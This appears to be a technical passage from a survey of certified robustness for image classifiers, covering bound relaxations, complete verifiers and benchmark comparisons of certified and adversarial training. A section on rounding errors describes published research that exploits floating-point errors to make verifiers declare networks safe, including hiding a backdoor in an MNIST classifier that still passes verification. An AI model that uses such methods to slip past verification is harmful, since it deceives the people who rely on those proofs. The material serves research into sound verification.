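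CROWN, a 2018 method, uses the same upper line but a different lower one. Its lower line is zero if the interval extends at least as far below zero as above it, and z otherwise. Both methods substitute these lines backwards through the layers until the bound on each output is a linear function of the pixels, so effects that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bound.

In the example with ReLUs, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2, or x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is tighter than IBP's 4 but still above the true maximum of 2.

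Substituting lines through every layer takes a lot of time and memory. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* introduced CROWN-IBP, which saves most of that time and memory by computing intervals for the inner layers with IBP and using CROWN's lines only to bound the final outputs. The full training recipe starts with this tighter bound and gradually shifts to the pure IBP bound.

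### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested whether tighter bounds give better training, as one would expect because the computed loss is closer to the true worst case. They trained the same networks with five relaxations, each used alone, and measured each relaxation's tightness by how much it could certify on one ordinarily trained network across a range of ε. One of the five, hBox, uses IBP's rectangle for unstable neurons but keeps exact linear relations everywhere else.

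| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | ran out of memory |

The percentages are certified accuracies. IBP had the highest in five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested, and CROWN-IBP beat it by 0.7 percentage points in the sixth.

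hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so the best weights for hBox certify at least as many images as the best weights for IBP. Gradient descent must therefore be failing to find them. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the tighter losses.

The first is discontinuity. An example is a network with an input x between −1 and 1, a single weight w, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is 1. While w is zero or below, CROWN uses the flat lower line and its lower bound is exactly 1. When w rises above zero, CROWN switches to the other line and the bound drops to about 0, although the network has hardly changed. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. IBP and the Wong–Kolter relaxation have no such jumps.

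The second property, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity, is how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. The slope λ is a ratio of two quantities that depend on the weights, and every layer builds new ratios out of old ones. When the first-layer weights move along a straight line, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly, while the Wong–Kolter and CROWN bounds change like a ratio of polynomials, whose degree could reach about 5 billion for a network with five linear layers of 100 neurons. That degree is a theoretical upper limit, but even a small fraction of it leaves many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck.

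Relaxations differ in several ways at once, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either property. Jovanović and colleagues therefore also tested two deliberately worsened versions of IBP. One widened every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount. The other widened it by an amount that never exceeded the fixed one but jumped as the weights changed. At one setting, the fixed widening gave 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. The version with occasional jumps did slightly better, at 81.8%, as its tighter bounds would suggest. Making the jumps a thousand times as frequent reduced this to 57.0%, with large differences between runs. This is good evidence that discontinuity can do harm by itself, though tighter bounds may be worth a few jumps.

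Lee and colleagues reached a related explanation by tracking the loss during training. While ε was small, the tighter methods had lower loss than IBP, but their loss varied sharply along the direction of each training step. By the time ε reached 8/255, IBP had the lowest loss. Their theory attributes the variation to the slopes of the lines, which are all zero in IBP. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes a degree of smoothness that CROWN, hBox and CROWN-IBP lack, though this limits the theorem more than the measurements.

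Lee and colleagues also built a relaxation meant to be both tight and smooth. It chooses the lower slopes with one gradient step, which tightens the bound and tends to set many of the slopes to zero. These are their certified accuracies for a small CIFAR-10 network, with each method checked by its own bound:

| ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | Wong and Kolter | Lee and colleagues |
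|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

The paradox thus occurs mainly with large balls. At 2/255, IBP is clearly the worst of the four. Part of that deficit may come from checking with IBP's own loose bound, which made Gowal and colleagues' results about six points worse at this radius. But even with an exact solver, they too found IBP worse at 2/255 than a method based on Wong and Kolter's. Smoothness alone isn't enough either. When Lee and colleagues set all the lower slopes of unstable neurons to zero, the loss became smooth, but the bounds were looser and the results worse.

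The results of CROWN-IBP's gradual shift to IBP fit this explanation. The shift raised certified accuracy from 26.66% to 33.06% at 8/255 but lowered it from 53.78% to 47.74% at 2/255. Losses that mix IBP with PGD are another way to avoid the problem.

### Deciding the cases that bounds leave open

When a bound fails to prove a property, a complete verifier can still determine whether the property holds, given enough time. Most use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough to settle each one. The natural place to split is an unstable neuron. In one case its input is negative and its output is zero, and in the other it passes its input on, so the neuron is linear in each case.

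Suppose someone wants to prove that y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) stays below 2.5 in the earlier example. The IBP bound of 4 and the linear bound of 3 both fail, so the verifier splits on z₁:

- If z₁ is negative, y equals ReLU(z₂), which is at most 2. This case is finished.
- If z₁ is zero or positive, y equals z₁ + ReLU(z₂), and the linear bound is still 3. The verifier splits again, on z₂.
  - If z₂ is negative, y equals z₁, which is at most 2.
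  - If z₂ is zero or positive, y equals z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

All three final cases are below 2.5, so the proof is complete. If the claim had been false, some case would eventually have produced an input that violates it.

With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. Exact verification is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Take a formula with m clauses of the form "A or B or not C", and ask whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. This is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. To encode it, give the network one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A ReLU for each clause computes

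$$\min(1, s) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s),$$

where s adds x for each plain variable in the clause and 1 − x for each negated one. A ReLU for each variable computes a penalty,

$$\min(x, 1-x) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1),$$

which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The output is the sum of the clause scores minus the penalties, and it can reach m only if the formula has a solution. The inputs fill an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, so a verifier that could quickly decide whether the output reaches m anywhere in a ball could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

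Real networks are often easier to verify than this worst case. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) give each unstable neuron a yes-or-no variable and pass the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. They verified a network with over 100,000 units, and their method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier method that did not use mixed integer programming. Stable neurons need no such variable, so a network with few unstable ones is much easier to check, though it may also be less accurate.

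The strongest current verifier is probably α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 round of an annual verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). It uses gradient ascent to adjust CROWN's lines and tighten each bound, includes the condition from each split when computing the bounds, and runs on graphics processors.

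Every verifier runs under a time limit, and a timeout means only that it found neither a proof nor an error. The competition gives zero points for a timeout, ten for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one. Papers that report certified accuracy usually count timeouts as failures. Gowal and colleagues counted an image as a failure if the verifier reached its ten-minute limit and a simpler proof also failed. For one small MNIST network at ε = 0.3, 58 of 10,000 images timed out, so the certified accuracy was at most 0.58 percentage points too low. For some other networks they could prove almost nothing in the time available, so those results are weak evidence of how robust the networks are.

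Incomplete verifiers leave the same doubt. Wong and Kolter noted that their check would flag every adversarial example within the ball, but also some harmless images. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) show how much the result can depend on the method. On one MNIST network, a fast linear verifier certified 14% of the images and a slower, generally tighter one certified 22%. Together they certified 36%, against an upper limit of 48%. The slower method had failed to converge on some images that the fast one could certify. Combining them is safe because one valid proof is enough to certify an image.

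### When rounding breaks a proof

These proofs treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation, and so do most verifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images around which the complete verifier MIPVerify declared a network robust, even though the network, when run, misclassified an input inside the ball.

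They took an image the verifier had certified and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to find the point in the ball where the right class had its smallest lead, and made random pixel changes of at most 0.0000002 around that point, searching for an input that rounding errors would make the network misclassify. They tried 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five standard implementations of the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

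This problem probably doesn't put published certified accuracies far off, because the attack needs images at the very edge of what can be proved. Loose bounds even give some protection, as CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. That protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network, and Jia and Rinard built one on which CROWN's proof was false.

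In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) took the idea of a hostile designer further by building a network with a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1 for a huge number ω. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁵⁴ gives 2⁵⁴, because the format has too few digits to record the difference. Working from left to right therefore gives 1, but adding the 1 before subtracting gives 0. The deployed network uses the first order, but the optimiser inside MIPVerify may rearrange the sum. In all 8,500 settings they tried, with each of three optimisers, the verifier reported that no error existed when one did.

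Weights this large look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues spread them over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights, and the trick still nearly always worked. They also used it to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. The altered network passes verification just as the original does, but brightening the top-left pixel triggers whatever behaviour the designer chose. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, presumably because the huge terms no longer cancel exactly. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to survive this defence.

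Jia and Rinard discuss more general repairs. Verifying a slightly larger ball than necessary guarantees nothing if the size of the numerical error is unknown. Exact arithmetic would make the verifier's proof correct, but the deployed network would also have to compute exactly, and no common software does that. A more practical option is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, with enough allowance for the rounding in the deployed network. The proof then holds only for implementations that the allowance covers, and switching to a faster chip with lower precision may invalidate it. The cleanest solution is to restrict weights and signals to a coarse grid of values, which eliminates rounding errors, but researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

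Some tools now take rounding into account. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, describe its bounds as sound for floating-point arithmetic. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims, because nobody knows the right answer for most benchmark problems. When two tools disagree, the competition accepts that a network has an error only if one of the tools produces an input that causes it. A tool is therefore penalised for a false proof only if a rival finds such an input. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) addresses this with a benchmark of networks that contain deliberately hidden errors, so any verifier that declares one of them safe is wrong.

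## A 2023 comparison on three image datasets

A network that is easy to verify is not necessarily harder to attack. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues trained some networks with adversarial training and others with certified training, then ran the same attacks on all of them. In most of their tests, adversarial training gave higher accuracy than certified training, both on clean images and under attack.

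Their adversarial training used ten steps of the improved PGD from AutoAttack. They compared it with four kinds of certified training: IBP, CROWN-IBP with its gradual shift to IBP, Wong and Kolter's relaxation (which they call COAP), and Fast-IBP. Fast-IBP is a version of IBP that needs far fewer passes through the training data (160 instead of 2,000 on CIFAR-10). The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. COAP takes too much computation for Tiny ImageNet, and none of the four scales to full ImageNet.

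De Bartolomeis and colleagues scored every network by its accuracy under a version of AutoAttack with extra restarts. This accuracy is evidence of which network resists attacks better, but a certified method can score lower and still produce the only network whose resistance is practical to prove. The measured gap may also somewhat overstate the true one, because the certified accuracy of IBP networks is often close to their attacked accuracy, which leaves little room for errors that the attack missed in those networks.

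For each dataset and norm, they compared adversarial training with the best of the certified methods. These are the largest gaps they report, in percentage points in favour of adversarial training:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | Gap in clean accuracy | Gap in attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.75 | 2 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36/255 | 25 | 15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 5/255 | 35 | 20 |

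The exception was MNIST under ℓ∞, where Fast-IBP kept 98.3% accuracy under attack and adversarial training kept 97.9%. The comparison used small ℓ2 radii because certified training broke down at larger ones. An attacker who spread the CIFAR-10 budget of 36/255 evenly over the image could change each pixel value by only about two thirds of a grey level.

The full CIFAR-10 results, here as attacked accuracy, depend heavily on the norm:

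| Norm and ε | Adversarial training | COAP | Fast-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 52.4% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 49.4% | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.2% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| ℓ2, 9/255 | 78.3% | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| ℓ2, 18/255 | 75.4% | 68.4% | 23.7% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% | 15.1% |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% | 10.0% |

The 15-point gap is for the ℓ2 ball. Under ℓ∞ at 2/255, COAP was only about 5 points behind adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was about 17 points lower. At the largest ℓ2 radius, Fast-IBP did no better than guessing among the ten classes.

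COAP, the tightest of the four relaxations, also performed best among them under ℓ2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and under ℓ∞ at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. So the paradox of certified training, in which looser bounds train better networks, did not appear in these settings. But tightness doesn't explain the whole ranking, because IBP is looser than CROWN-IBP and yet kept 32.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, compared with 22.0% for CROWN-IBP.

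### Unequal training and missing methods

Training conditions for the image networks differed between methods. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training used 150 passes through the data, COAP 60, Fast-IBP 160, and IBP and CROWN-IBP 2,000 each, and the optimisers also differed. For the certified methods, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used the settings proposed by each method's inventors.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, criticise these inconsistencies and call the adversarial training baseline weak. Their own results suggest that Fast-IBP's narrow lead at 8/255 came from that weakness. They trained a seven-layer network for 160 passes with each method. At 8/255, ten-step PGD training reached 40.14% accuracy under AutoAttack and IBP reached 29.43%. IBP led only at 16/255 and above, by less than two points, and neither method exceeded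 22% there.

Fast-IBP's lead on MNIST, the exception, also shrinks against a stronger baseline. At ε = 0.3 in the 2023 comparison, adversarial training kept 90.5% accuracy under attack and Fast-IBP kept 94.2%. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) later reported 93.83% for PGD adversarial training.

Weak certified training could explain the cases in which adversarial training won, but a weak adversarial baseline could not, since a stronger one would have won by more. Mao and colleagues found that researchers had systematically under-tuned the certified methods as well. When Mao and colleagues tuned both kinds of training and included newer losses, the gap was narrower. The results also depend on what the methods are tuned for. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* points out that certified methods have settings that trade clean accuracy against certified robustness.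 One trained network per method and radius gives a single point on that trade-off, so another setting might have closed some of the gap in clean accuracy.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested only convex relaxations used without an attack, although losses that mix IBP with PGD already existed in 2023. They also left out randomised smoothing, which certifies a prediction by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input, on the grounds that researchers already understood its drawbacks much better. Their result is therefore best read as a finding about convex relaxations as people used them in 2023, not about certified defences in general.

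### Shape, radius and margin

De Bartolomeis and colleagues then looked for properties of the task that widen the gap. They used COAP to represent certified training and, for most of these experiments, replaced images with points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, one sphere for each class. The distance between the spheres is the *margin*, the smallest possible distance between two points of different classes. Each network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and was trained on 500 points.

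On this task, a sphere halfway between the two classes separates them perfectly, even under any perturbation shorter than half the margin. Several of the experiments use a margin of 20 and a perturbation radius of 5, so their errors under attack come from the training method or the network, not from an impossible task. Both methods also got the same search over learning rates, so the comparison is more even than the one on images.

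**Shape.** The first experiment kept the radius fixed and changed the directions in which an attacker could move. De Bartolomeis and colleagues drew k random directions s₁, …, s_k at right angles to one another and allowed only the perturbations

$$\mathcal{B}_{\epsilon,k}=\{\beta s_j : |\beta|\le\epsilon,\; 1\le j\le k\}.$$

They measured how well these perturbations line up with the *signal direction*, the shortest path from a point to the ideal boundary. On the spheres, this path runs straight towards or away from the centre. Their measure was the cosine of the angle between the signal direction and the closest allowed perturbation. In ten dimensions, the cosine averages about 0.26 for one random direction and 0.61 for the best of ten.

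The gap was wider with more directions. On the spheres, it reached as much as 25 percentage points in clean accuracy and 45 in accuracy under attack. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the largest gaps were 15 points in clean accuracy and 5 under attack.

Each of these perturbation sets consists of a few line segments, so a program can search along every segment and find the worst point almost exactly. Adversarial training then minimises the true worst-case loss, and accuracy under attack is practically equal to true robust accuracy. The gap in this experiment therefore can't be due to attacks that missed the worst points. It is less clear that alignment causes the gap, because each added direction improves alignment but also enlarges the set the network must defend. Rotating a fixed number of directions towards the signal would have separated the two effects.

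On the spheres, the gap grew steadily with the radius ε, as it did on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, where COAP's deficit under attack rose from 1.6 points at 9/255 to 24.4 at 72/255. Other results in the same study did not follow this pattern. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, COAP's deficit was 4.9 points at 2/255, 10.3 at 4/255 and 7.7 at 8/255. On MNIST under ℓ∞, Fast-IBP's lead over adversarial training grew from 0.4 points at ε = 0.1 to 21.7 at ε = 0.4, although the weak baseline probably accounts for part of that.

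**Margin.** The distance between classes in CIFAR-10 is fixed, so De Bartolomeis and colleagues varied the margin only on the spheres. As the margin shrank, the gap between adversarial and certified training rose to about 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 points in accuracy under attack.

Radius and margin are close to being one factor. A robust boundary has to stay at least ε away from both classes, which leaves a corridor whose width is the margin minus 2ε. A ReLU network has to draw its boundary from straight pieces, and a narrower corridor needs more of them. In two dimensions, the number is easy to work out. If the classes are circles of radius 10 and 30, the boundary must be a polygon that fits between radius 10 + ε and radius 30 − ε, and a polygon with n sides can fit only if

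$$\cos(\pi/n)\;\ge\;\frac{10+\epsilon}{30-\epsilon}.$$

Four sides are enough at ε = 5, but eight are needed at ε = 9. Keeping ε at 5 and shrinking the outer circle to a radius of 22 also raises the number needed, to seven.

### Unstable neurons

De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that all three factors act through unstable neurons, those whose range of possible inputs to the ReLU runs from a negative number l to a positive number u. The decision boundary can bend only where some neuron switches between on and off, so a network whose boundary has many bends near the data tends to have many unstable neurons.

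COAP loses information only at unstable neurons, where the vertical distance between its two parallel lines is

$$\frac{u\,|l|}{u+|l|}.$$

For a neuron whose interval is centred on 1, this slack is zero when the interval's radius is at most 1, 0.75 when the radius is 2, and 1.875 when it is 4. The slack also widens the intervals in the next layer, which can make more neurons in that layer unstable.

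During training, the slack can make the computed bounds include outputs that no input in the ball produces. If those outputs belong to the wrong class, the loss penalises the network even if it classifies every input in the ball correctly. De Bartolomeis and colleagues call this over-regularisation. It would be worst where the data need a decision boundary with many bends. Adversarial training would avoid this problem because it uses only the network's actual outputs.

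They counted unstable neurons, each of which adds one relaxed constraint, over the course of training. The count rose with better alignment and a larger radius on both the spheres and CIFAR-10, and with a smaller margin on the spheres. In an earlier workshop paper, *Certified defences hurt generalisation*, the same four researchers had attributed poorer generalisation to the number of relaxed constraints and to alignment with the signal direction.

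The evidence for this explanation is stronger for the radius and margin than for unstable neurons. On the spheres, the experimenters set the radius and margin themselves and held the rest of the task fixed, so it is reasonable to say that these changes widened the gap, at least for COAP and small networks. The evidence on unstable neurons is only correlational. De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can change their number while keeping everything else the same. A harder task could produce both more unstable neurons and a wider gap without one causing the other.

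Mao and colleagues later estimated the share of unstable neurons in trained MNIST networks by sampling points in the ball, and found consistently fewer after certified training than after adversarial training. For one pair of networks trained at ε = 0.1, the shares differed by a factor of three. A high count in the finished network therefore can't explain why certified training does worse. Removing unstable neurons may instead cause the damage, since a network with fewer of them can bend in fewer places near the data.

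Other explanations do not depend on counting neurons. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failures of tight relaxations to losses that are hard to optimise, and this difficulty could also affect COAP on the spheres. Another possibility is that no suitable network exists. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work showing that, for some simple functions of one variable, no ReLU network has exact IBP bounds.

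Computing the COAP loss of the adversarially trained network on the spheres would test the optimisation account fairly directly. If this loss were lower than that of the COAP-trained network, gradient descent must have missed a better solution. If it were higher, the less accurate network would score better on COAP's own objective, which would point to the looseness of the bounds.

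## CTBench: both kinds of training on the same seven-layer network

Certified methods newer than those De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested combine computed bounds with an attack. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues compared several of these mixed methods with pure IBP and adversarial training, using the same seven-layer network and tuning every method systematically. On CIFAR-10, the best mixed method was about five or six percentage points behind the best adversarial training in accuracy under attack, but a verifier could prove most of the mixed method's robustness.

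### Three ways to mix an attack with bounds

The loss at a point found by PGD usually underestimates the worst-case loss in the ball, and the IBP loss overestimates it, often by a lot. SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP give losses in between.

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, proposed SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an attack point. A setting λ fixes the size of the box as a fraction of ε. With ε at eight grey levels and λ = 0.7, the values that CTBench used for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each training image goes through these steps:

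1. Run PGD to find a point in the ball with a high loss.
2. Clip that point so that no pixel value is more than 2.4 levels from the original image.
3. Use IBP to compute the worst-case logits over a box that extends 5.6 levels in each direction from the clipped point. The box stays inside the ball, because 2.4 + 5.6 = 8, and it still contains the point that PGD found.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on those logits.

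As λ approaches zero this becomes adversarial training, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary IBP training. Shrinking the box reduces the overestimate more than proportionally. For example, if a neuron's input interval is centred on −1 with a radius of 4, its input runs from −5 to 3 and its ReLU output from 0 to 3. With a radius of 2, the output runs from 0 to 1, so halving the input width cuts the output width to a third. Müller and colleagues proved that the output width of a ReLU grows faster than linearly with the input width, on average, when negative centres outnumber positive ones, as they do in trained networks.

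TAPS, introduced in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023), divides the network instead of the ball. It uses IBP for the first layers, which gives an interval for each neuron at the dividing point. It then runs PGD inside this box of neuron values, through the remaining layers, with a separate search for each wrong class. The box includes combinations of values that no image in the ball can produce, which makes the estimated worst-case loss too high. PGD may miss the worst combination, which makes the estimate too low, so the two errors partly cancel. On a small test network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's.

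Training the first layers this way requires a gradient that describes how the point found by PGD would move if the edges of the box moved, but this gradient is not properly defined. Mao, Müller and colleagues use a simple rule instead. An edge gets full weight if the point lies on it, and the weight falls steadily to zero as the point approaches the middle of the interval.

MTL-IBP is the simplest of the three. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, took a weighted sum of the two losses:

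$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The best weight depends heavily on the size of the ball. In CTBench, α was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

The true worst-case loss lies between the two losses in the sum, so for each image some value of α would give it exactly. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues tested whether the training loss closest to the true one on average produces the best network. They did this for SABR, MTL-IBP and a close relative of MTL-IBP, using branch and bound to get a tighter estimate of the true loss. The networks with the best trade-off between clean and robust performance came from losses above this estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The result at 2/255 is firmer because the estimate was itself an upper bound, so the best training loss must have overestimated the true one. Like the paradox of certified training, this suggests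 that a more accurate estimate of the worst case does not necessarily produce a better network. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues think it matters more that a single setting can move the loss all the way from the attack to the bound.

### Why the certificates are still valid

None of the three mixed losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates come from a separate step after training, when a verifier tries to prove, for each test image, that the network labels every point in the full ball correctly. Such a proof is valid however the weights were chosen, even at random. Pure IBP training needs this step too, because the bounds it computes during training cover only the training images.

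Mixing in an attack does make the proof harder to find. These are certified accuracies for three of the CTBench networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using increasingly powerful verifiers:

| Training method | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

MN-BaB is a complete verifier based on branch and bound. The MTL-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy of the three when checked with MN-BaB, but it would have almost no certified accuracy with IBP bounds alone. The full check took about 75 hours for this network and 36 hours for the IBP network. Mao and colleagues also compared MN-BaB with another branch-and-bound verifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at the same radius, and the two gave different results on only 15.

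### Results on CIFAR-10

The shared network, CNN7, has five convolutional and two fully connected layers and more than 10 million parameters. Mao and colleagues trained it with two adversarial methods, standard PGD training and EDAC. EDAC, from *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) by Zhang, Backes and Zhang, trains on adversarial examples that the network labels with less confidence. With ordinary training, CNN7 has a clean accuracy of 91.27%.

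| ε | Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| 2/255 | TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 |
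| 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| 8/255 | TAPS | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

Mao and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack. For the others, they combined PGD with MN-BaB's search for errors, which they found slightly stronger on such networks.

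"About 0" means that the verifier proved robustness for none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The true robust accuracy of the PGD network at 2/255 could still be anywhere up to 72.41%. Ten images are a small sample, and even if the verifier could prove robustness for a quarter of all test images, it would prove it for none of ten random ones about 6% of the time. Checking all 7,241 images that survived AutoAttack would give a more precise figure, but could take up to 84 days at 1,000 seconds each.

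MTL-IBP's true robust accuracy is tightly bounded, between 64.41% and 67.69% at 2/255 and between 35.41% and 36.02% at 8/255. Its attacked accuracy is lower than EDAC's by 4.7 points at 2/255 and 6.5 points at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is lower by 10.4 and 24.7 points, so the main drawback of certified training at 8/255 is the loss of clean accuracy.

SABR and MTL-IBP narrowly beat PGD training under attack at 8/255, but the PGD baseline looks weak, since EDAC scored more than six points higher on the same network. The gap may be due to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on test images late in training while it keeps improving on training images. Zhang, Backes and Zhang found that their method, EDAC, reduces robust overfitting.

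On MNIST, certified training sacrifices very little accuracy. At ε = 0.1, TAPS reached 98.52% certified accuracy, while the best adversarially trained network had 98.97% accuracy under attack, without proofs. At ε = 0.3, the TAPS network had 93.95% certified accuracy, and the PGD network had 93.83% accuracy under attack. The TAPS network is therefore certainly more robust than the PGD network on the test set, by at least 12 images in 10,000. EDAC had 95.02% accuracy under attack, so we can't tell from these figures whether EDAC or TAPS is more robust.

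### A small network for adversarial training

Using one network for every method isolates the effect of the training loss, but it doesn't show the best each approach can do. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), most adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used WRN-28-10 or WRN-34-10, which have about 36 and 46 million parameters. Larger networks were more robust, and both depth and width helped. A 46-layer network beat a wider 28-layer one by 0.96 points, although both took about the same time to train. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues is much larger still and was trained on generated images. Its accuracy under attack at 8/255 is almost 74%, compared with 42.48% for the best CTBench network.

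Certified training benefits less from larger networks, because IBP's overestimate grows rapidly with depth and complete verifiers may need exponentially more time as size increases. A different architecture can help, however. For SortNet, which was designed for ℓ∞ robustness, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues list 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255 and 54.84% clean accuracy. That certified accuracy is about five points higher than any CTBench network's, so results on CNN7 also understate what certified defences can do at this radius.

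### What better tuning changed

Before tuning anything, Mao and colleagues fixed errors in earlier code. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values by their mean and spread over the current batch of images. Some earlier programs used one set of means and spreads for the attack and another for the loss, so they attacked a slightly different network from the one they were training. CTBench uses the same set for both.

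Fixing the code and tuning the settings helped older methods more than newer ones. At 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from a published 52.85% to 55.99%, and MTL-IBP's from 63.24% to 64.41%, so MTL-IBP's lead shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4. At 8/255, its lead shrank from 0.47 points to 0.13, or 13 test images. Mao and colleagues could partly separate the two causes in only one case, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The published settings gave 93.18% in the new code, compared with the published 93.10%. Better settings raised this to 93.80%, so most of that gain came from tuning.

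Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP had higher certified accuracy than in their original papers but about 1.3 points lower clean accuracy, so it is hard to say whether the change is an improvement. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) avoided this problem by comparing whole trade-off curves.

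For each method and radius, they ran 300 trials, using a statistical model of earlier results to choose which settings to try next. They kept the networks that no other network from the same method beat on both clean and certified accuracy. During the search they used fast, incomplete verifiers, and only the networks on the final curve (or a selection of them) went to α,β-CROWN. The following table compares CTBench's results with one point from each new curve:

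| Dataset and ε | Method | CTBench: clean | CTBench: certified | 2026 search: clean | 2026 search: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 42.10% | 27.42% |
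| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

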